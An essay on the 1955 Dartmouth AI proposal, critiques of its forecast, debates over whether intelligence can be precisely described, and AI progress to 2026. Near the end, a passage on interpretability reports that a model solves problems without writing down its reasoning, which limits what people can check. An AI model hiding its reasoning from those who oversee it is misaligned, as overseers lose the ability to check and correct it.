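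The disappointment does not seem to have made McCarthy cautious at once. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1988 claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This is weaker evidence than a statement by McCarthy from the time. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it is hardly a forecast. At AI@50 he considered human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. The others who had been there in 1956 still disagreed. Selfridge did not expect human-level AI by that date, and More thought machines very unlikely ever to match human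 imagination.

### A careful proposal that was "very wrong"

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh made the most detailed outside assessment in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They classified the Dartmouth forecast as a plan, meaning a prediction that carrying out certain steps will achieve a certain goal. They found little sign of overconfidence in the full text. The proposers had divided the problem sensibly, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient and understood that ordinary language differs from formal language. Some of them had helped to build computers, so they had first-hand experience of what the machines could do.

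Armstrong and colleagues also reconstruct why the proposers might have been confident. They were used to approaching complex problems by making a simple model and improving it until it was useful, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. Computers already did calculations that had required skilled people. Nobody yet knew that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, would be among the hardest to program. But there were grounds for doubt even in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and early successes might have come from the easiest problems. The IBM 701's memory was also so small that anyone who expected to build a thinking machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

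The proposers forecast an advance on at least one of the tasks. They did not forecast that anyone would complete the tasks, and they made no general claim about how hard the tasks were. Rochester even left his own timescale open. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the predictions were "very wrong". They write that all the tasks were "much harder to accomplish than they claimed at the time" and that nobody had completed them by 2014. They ask what could have led the four men "to predict that AI would be easy", but the forecast contains no such prediction. They also do not ask whether anyone carried out the plan, although their own classification makes that the obvious question.

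Armstrong and colleagues have a case against the proposal as a whole, which made confident claims about the capacity of computers and Minsky's learning machine. A little more humility, as they suggest, would have improved the text. But the verdict "very wrong" fits McCarthy's private hope much better than it fits the sentence they quote.

An earlier blog post, *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, shows how much less reasonable the sentence seems when read alone. Its writer had known the proposal mainly for its "absurd optimism", but after reading the rest thought that a rational reader in 1955 would have concluded that "AI is probably imminent". When a commenter asked what a "significant advance" would have been, someone suggested proper theories of abstraction and of natural language, and machines that could withstand randomness and error. This answer is reasonably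 based on the research plans, but it makes the forecast much harder to fulfil. The workshop produced no such theory of abstraction or language, and Solomonoff's paper was only a first step towards a theory of how machines might generalise.

Armstrong and colleagues also posted their case study online as *AI prediction case study 1*. The first commenter objected that the forecast was less like an ordinary prediction than an industrial project estimate, because it gave a scope, an amount of effort and a schedule. On this view, it should be compared with other ambitious projects that had to solve unknown problems, such as Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a failed ten-year plan, announced in 1981, to build intelligent computers. The commenter added that people usually make such estimates by fitting the work to the deadline and budget, when they should start from the work and its risks.

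McCarthy took the estimate of one summer from a RAND study on a different subject. The proposal specified ten men working for two months, but "a significant advance" was too vague a goal for anyone to calculate whether that effort was enough. In any case, attendance was too low for the project to get that much effort.

### Hype, mythology and the shared vision

People often mention the Dartmouth forecast together with much bolder later predictions. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 and thinks that much of it was real. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But Muehlhauser also found that writers commonly exaggerate the optimism of the period. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, though in an adjacent passage he expected people to keep an economic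 advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Shannon, who had signed the proposal, was among the sceptics. He said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success", and that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's claim, six years earlier, that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than machine capacity. Optimism was still far from universal at the end of the period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years,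 and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

Writers still exaggerate about the workshop itself. Hertog calls McCarthy "bullish", but her evidence is a sentence from Minsky's research plan that she misattributes to McCarthy. She also writes that funding dried up when the workshop failed to deliver. But McCarthy and Minsky easily got support for an AI project at MIT in 1958, and the histories that Muehlhauser consulted place the cuts in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

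James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who organised AI@50, took a middle position. He thought the summer had fallen short of expectations in some respects, partly because the participants did not agree on a general theory of the field or of learning. In his view, their shared vision that computers can be made to perform intelligent tasks launched the field. This explains why the participants could disagree so much and still see themselves as working on one subject. It is harder to credit the summer with that vision, since the proposal had already stated it as a conjecture and several participants had been acting on something like it for years.

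The historian Ronald Kline examined that earlier work in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011). In the abstract, he calls the workshop the official "birthplace" of AI, putting the word in quotation marks, and says he will use unpublished archives to give a new account of how the field was related to cybernetics and automata studies. Grace Solomonoff cites the article for the view that the workshop is just "a piece of AI mythology". That phrase is too dismissive if it means that nothing came of the summer, because the geometry prover did. But it is a fair warning about credit, because the two programs with the best results in 1956 were already under way at RAND and IBM.

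### Was the name the real success?

McCarthy thought that the workshop's main product was the idea of artificial intelligence as a branch of science, and many at Dartmouth agree. On its page for the October 2026 anniversary conference, "What Must Remain Human?", the college says that the 1956 project "launched the field of artificial intelligence" and that the term originated in Hanover. But the name was already in the proposal of August 1955, when McCarthy was spending the summer at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York. It would have existed even if the Rockefeller Foundation had refused to fund the workshop, so at most the workshop made it better known.

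McCarthy's evidence that the name mattered is a 1958 conversation at MIT, in which he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, the head of its electronics research laboratory, that they wanted to start an AI project. Wiesner was enthusiastic, and McCarthy credited the workshop with sparing them a "blank stare". In a fuller account to the Computer History Museum, McCarthy said they asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and Wiesner offered them six graduate students as well. Wiesner had already promised to support six mathematics students on a large grant and did not know what to do with them, so he had a reason to be welcoming whatever they called the subject.

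Other evidence about the name's effect is mixed. Newell and Simon, whom McCarthy considered the furthest ahead in 1956, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years, with no obvious harm to it. IBM had Samuel's checkers program and Gelernter's geometry prover, but by McCarthy's account it turned against AI in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983, so a well-known name did not protect the research there. The name did eventually become standard, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that people adopted it quickly without any formal definition. That vagueness probably helped a field whose members could not agree on a method. Trenchard More never liked either "artificial" or "intelligence" as a term for it.

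## Can intelligence be precisely described?

The forecast covered only the summer of 1956, but people still argue about the proposal's conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal did not specify who would write the description, and much of the later disagreement is about that question.

### From a description to a machine

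The step from an exact description to a working machine rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a universal computer can imitate any machine described by a finite table of rules. For example, a turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again after a push. Its table has four entries, one for each combination of state (locked or unlocked) and input (coin or push), and each entry gives the next state. The universal computer keeps the table and the current state in memory, reads the input, looks up the entry, changes the state and repeats. This loop doesn't depend on turnstiles, so the same computer can imitate a different machine if it is given a new table. McCarthy still relied on this principle half a century after Dartmouth, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of answers for lay readers, that a computer can simulate any kind of machine.

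However, the description has to be a procedure, and an exact statement of the goal may not supply one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gives the example of asking whether a machine with a certain description will ever answer "yes" to any question. This question is precise, but no computer can answer every question of this kind correctly, even with unlimited memory. Some people took this kind of result to show that minds can do things that machines cannot. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the same limits.

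### Two readings

The conjecture could mean that people can work out how each feature of intelligence operates and write it down, or only that some exact description of each feature exists, whoever or whatever finds it. The second claim is weaker, because a description can exist without people being able to identify it. For example, every text has a shortest program that prints it, but as McCarthy notes, proving that a particular program is the shortest is an unsolvable problem.

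The proposers probably expected people to write the precise description of intelligence. McCarthy and colleagues named "our inability to write programs" as a bigger obstacle than machine capacity, and three of their four aims would presumably have needed a lot of programming. But they also listed neuron nets, which get part of their organisation from training, so the proposal also leaves room for the reading that such a description only has to exist.

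Neither reading implies that the work is quick. Turing reckoned that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce

1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

which was roughly what he thought a machine might need to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He added that this assumed "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Blind search would be far worse, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different programs of just 1,000 binary digits. The conjecture could therefore be true and still give no support to a forecast about one summer.

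### Skill and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the authorship reading for years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he used the example of betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that used a fixed list would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus argued that people keep such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness without having to list them.

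Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, applied a related argument to physical skill. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not consciously follow this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that they follow it unconsciously, any more than the planets solve differential equations as they go round the sun. He concluded that a formula which describes a skill from outside may be no use for reproducing the performance.

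Turing had answered an earlier version of this objection, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. The objection was that no set of rules can tell people what to do in every situation. A driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if both come on together. Turing agreed, but denied that this made people different from machines. He distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that apply to a person's body. People might obey complete laws of behaviour even if they have no complete rules of conduct.

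Failing to find such laws would be weak evidence that none exist, because even a simple machine that can be described exactly can be hard to work out from outside. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a new number.

Dreyfus objected in 1972 that this reply confused two kinds of law. He accepted that the human body presumably obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations. But the computer would then be processing information about chemistry, whereas the person had been thinking about horses and jockeys. In 1965 he had also argued that the simulation was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take too long. He therefore conceded something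 very close to the existence reading. His main objection was to the idea that people could write rules at the level of thought.

In support, Dreyfus cited H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. A computer as heavy as the earth, running for a billion years, could process about 4 × 10⁹¹ bits, too few to try every combination of 310 yes-or-no choices. The limit is much weaker evidence against simulating a brain, because the brain is under the same limit and weighs only about 1.4 kilograms. A simulation might need far more processing than the brain does, but Bremermann's limit does not show how much more.

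In a 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none would work. This is a fair criticism of Dreyfus's 1965 suggestion that "the boundary may be near". In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh credit Dreyfus with understanding why the programs of the time were in trouble, but fault him for thinking digital computers were close to their limit.

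Dreyfus thought further progress needed a different type of machine, and he quoted Shannon's idea of one whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes modern neural networks quite well, except that they run on digital computers.

### Simulating a mind and having one

John Searle's 1980 objection concerns a different claim. He imagined a person in a room who cannot read Chinese but has a rule book for answering questions written in it. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply that the book prescribes and passes it back. The replies make sense to Chinese readers outside, but the person does not know what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough, by itself, for understanding.

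This argument does not refute the conjecture, which requires a machine only to "simulate" intelligence. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet, as Searle pointed out, but it is still a simulation of a storm. Searle even assumes in his story that the simulation succeeds, because someone must have described the use of Chinese precisely enough to write the rule book. He was arguing against the further claim that running the right program is enough to give a machine a mind. The proposers may well have believed that too, since they wrote of a "truly intelligent machine", but the conjecture does not depend on it.

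Geoffrey Jefferson had raised an early version of this objection in a 1949 lecture, saying he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that we can't be sure other people think either, but we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

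### McCarthy's attempt to write down common sense

McCarthy spent much of his career trying to show that people could write a precise description of intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper from the late 1950s, he observed that programs were beginning to solve problems that people find difficult, while nobody had yet programmed some of the simplest everyday reasoning. He proposed stating ordinary facts in a formal language, probably part of the predicate calculus, which is the logic of "all", "some" and the relations between things. A program would then draw conclusions from them. In his best-known example, the program has to work out how someone at a desk at home can get to the airport. Given facts about walking, driving, and where the desk and car are, it should conclude that the person can walk to the car and drive.

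Exceptions make this difficult. In ordinary logic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one, so logicians call it monotonic. People often withdraw conclusions. If they hear that Tweety is a bird, they infer that Tweety can fly, and they change their minds when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. A nonmonotonic logic tries to capture this. Suppose a program has two premises:

Bird(Tweety)

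Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Flies(x)

The second premise means that any bird that is not abnormal flies. Both premises are true in some situations where Tweety is normal and flies, and in others where Tweety is abnormal and does not fly. It therefore does not follow in ordinary logic that Tweety flies. In a nonmonotonic logic, a conclusion can follow if it holds in the situations with the fewest abnormal things, and Tweety flies in those. If we then give the program the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, Tweety has to be abnormal, and the conclusion that Tweety flies no longer follows.

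In 2006, McCarthy acknowledged that nobody had found a sufficiently general way to do this. For particular subjects, the human designer often chose which situations to prefer and left only the monotonic reasoning to the computer. McCarthy also wanted logic to treat concepts and contexts as objects, and to handle things that have no if-and-only-if definition. He wanted programs that could reason about their own methods and choose efficient ones, but "after all these years" he had no specific proposals. He saw no "well accepted plausible plan" for reaching human-level AI. His difficulties do not disprove the authorship reading, which is only about what is possible in principle, but few people had tried harder than he had to write the description.

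### Descriptions that nobody wrote

Turing had suggested avoiding most of the writing by programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. McCarthy thought in 2007 that this would work eventually, but that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Researchers had split early between the two approaches. In an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe one school that relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and another that relied on statistics and took learning as its model.

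Today's language models belong to the second school. People specify exactly the form of a neural network and how it learns, and training finds the weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. The basic task is to predict the next word of a text.

Suppose a very small program has to continue "the kettle is on the" and knows only three possible words. It gives each word a score s, then turns the scores into probabilities:

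p(word) = e^s(word) ÷ (the sum of e^s over all three words)

In the training text, the next word is "stove". The loss, which measures how badly the program did, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to "stove" and the logarithm is the natural one. If p is 1, the loss is zero, and as p approaches zero the loss grows without limit. With all the scores at zero, p is 1/3 and the loss is about 1.10. Calculus shows how to reduce it fastest: raise the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − p, and lower each of the others in proportion to its own probability. One step of size 1 gives these results:

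| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.576 |
| table | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.212 |
| moon | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.212 |

The loss is now −log 0.576, or about 0.55. If other examples continue with "table", later steps will pull the probabilities back. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word follows. A large model calculates its scores from billions of weights, so training has to work backwards through the calculation to find how each weight affected the loss. Training repeats this over a huge amount of text, and developers then usually train the model further on particular tasks. People wrote the whole procedure without writing any rule about kettles.

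The finished network is an exact description in the sense the conjecture requires, because anyone with its weights, its arithmetic and a big enough computer can run it. Each thing it can do is therefore evidence for the existence reading. The authorship reading is harder to judge. People have precisely described one way of learning, which is the only feature of intelligence named in the conjecture, but they have not described how the trained network writes a sentence or finds a proof. The proposers expected a description to lead to a machine, whereas people build a neural network first and then try to understand it.

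### The four aims in 2026

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the proposal's tasks. Researchers have since made great progress on all four aims.

The clearest case is solving problems once reserved for humans. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, according to the company's *Milestone* page. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős showed that a grid gives many such pairs when the number of points is large, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements that do.

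Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reports that the result is correct but raises questions about how mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas. Nan Boyi (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers as saying he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thought the model succeeded because it persisted with approaches that people would have considered a waste of time. He also stressed that people had taken part in the research.

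The same result is evidence about language. Even an abridged version of the model's reasoning is more than 75,000 words long, about the length of the first Harry Potter novel. McCarthy had planned an artificial language in which a machine could state conjectures and refer to its own progress, but language models learned to do both in ordinary English.

Some of the best evidence on abstractions and concepts comes from inside the networks. Researchers at Anthropic built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into words by using the effect of small changes there. For instance, a network asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might represent "France" before answering "Paris". In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the network's internal states into clusters,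 fits each cluster separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. This version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts that a model uses in its reasoning. Nobody programmed these concepts, and they may not closely resemble human ones.

On self-improvement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. This self-improvement is indirect, in that models help people build later models.

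The people who build AI systems cannot yet fully explain how those systems work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced a shift towards safety work that might bring benefits within 18 months, and acknowledged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

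Difficulty was only part of the reason. Lindsey also thought that current safety work urgently needed the team's help. But a model's written reasoning cannot fill the gap. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The existence reading now has strong support across all four aims, while the authorship reading is still largely a hope.

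### Was machine capacity the obstacle?

The capacity claim is easier to test because the numbers are so far apart. Turing had also thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", but he estimated the hardware needed. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. The IBM 701's working memory held about 74,000, so by Turing's estimate it might have been more than 13,000 times too small.

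The gap in speed is much larger. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 is far weaker than the best models of 2026, so it is a conservative choice. At 16,000 additions a second, an IBM 701 would have needed

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 16,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10²¹ seconds

or about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Even that is generous, because the 701 took eight times as long to multiply as to add.

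Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, made the general case against the proposal's claim that machine capacity was not the major obstacle in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build in what they knew about the task, and general methods of search and learning overtook these efforts as computing became cheaper. New ideas were also necessary, since nobody in 1955 knew how to train a large network with many layers, but even someone who knew how could not have trained a useful language model on an IBM 701.

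McCarthy still held his view in his 2007 answers, where he said he thought computers had already been "fast enough" 30 years earlier and that people simply did not know how to program them. This is a weaker claim than the one he signed in 1955. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could do up to 160 million operations a second, about 10,000 times as many as the 701, but it would still have needed some four billion years to train GPT-4.

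Such calculations do not refute his other argument. He wrote that when computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, their programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. On this view, training GPT-4 took so much computation because people understand so little about language. Nobody has ruled out the much smaller program that a better understanding might allow.

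But one of McCarthy's own examples counts against him. He called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and thought they lacked the human method of dividing a position into parts, analysing them separately and then considering how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol using trained neural networks, search and a great deal of computing, without its programmers first working out how people do this.
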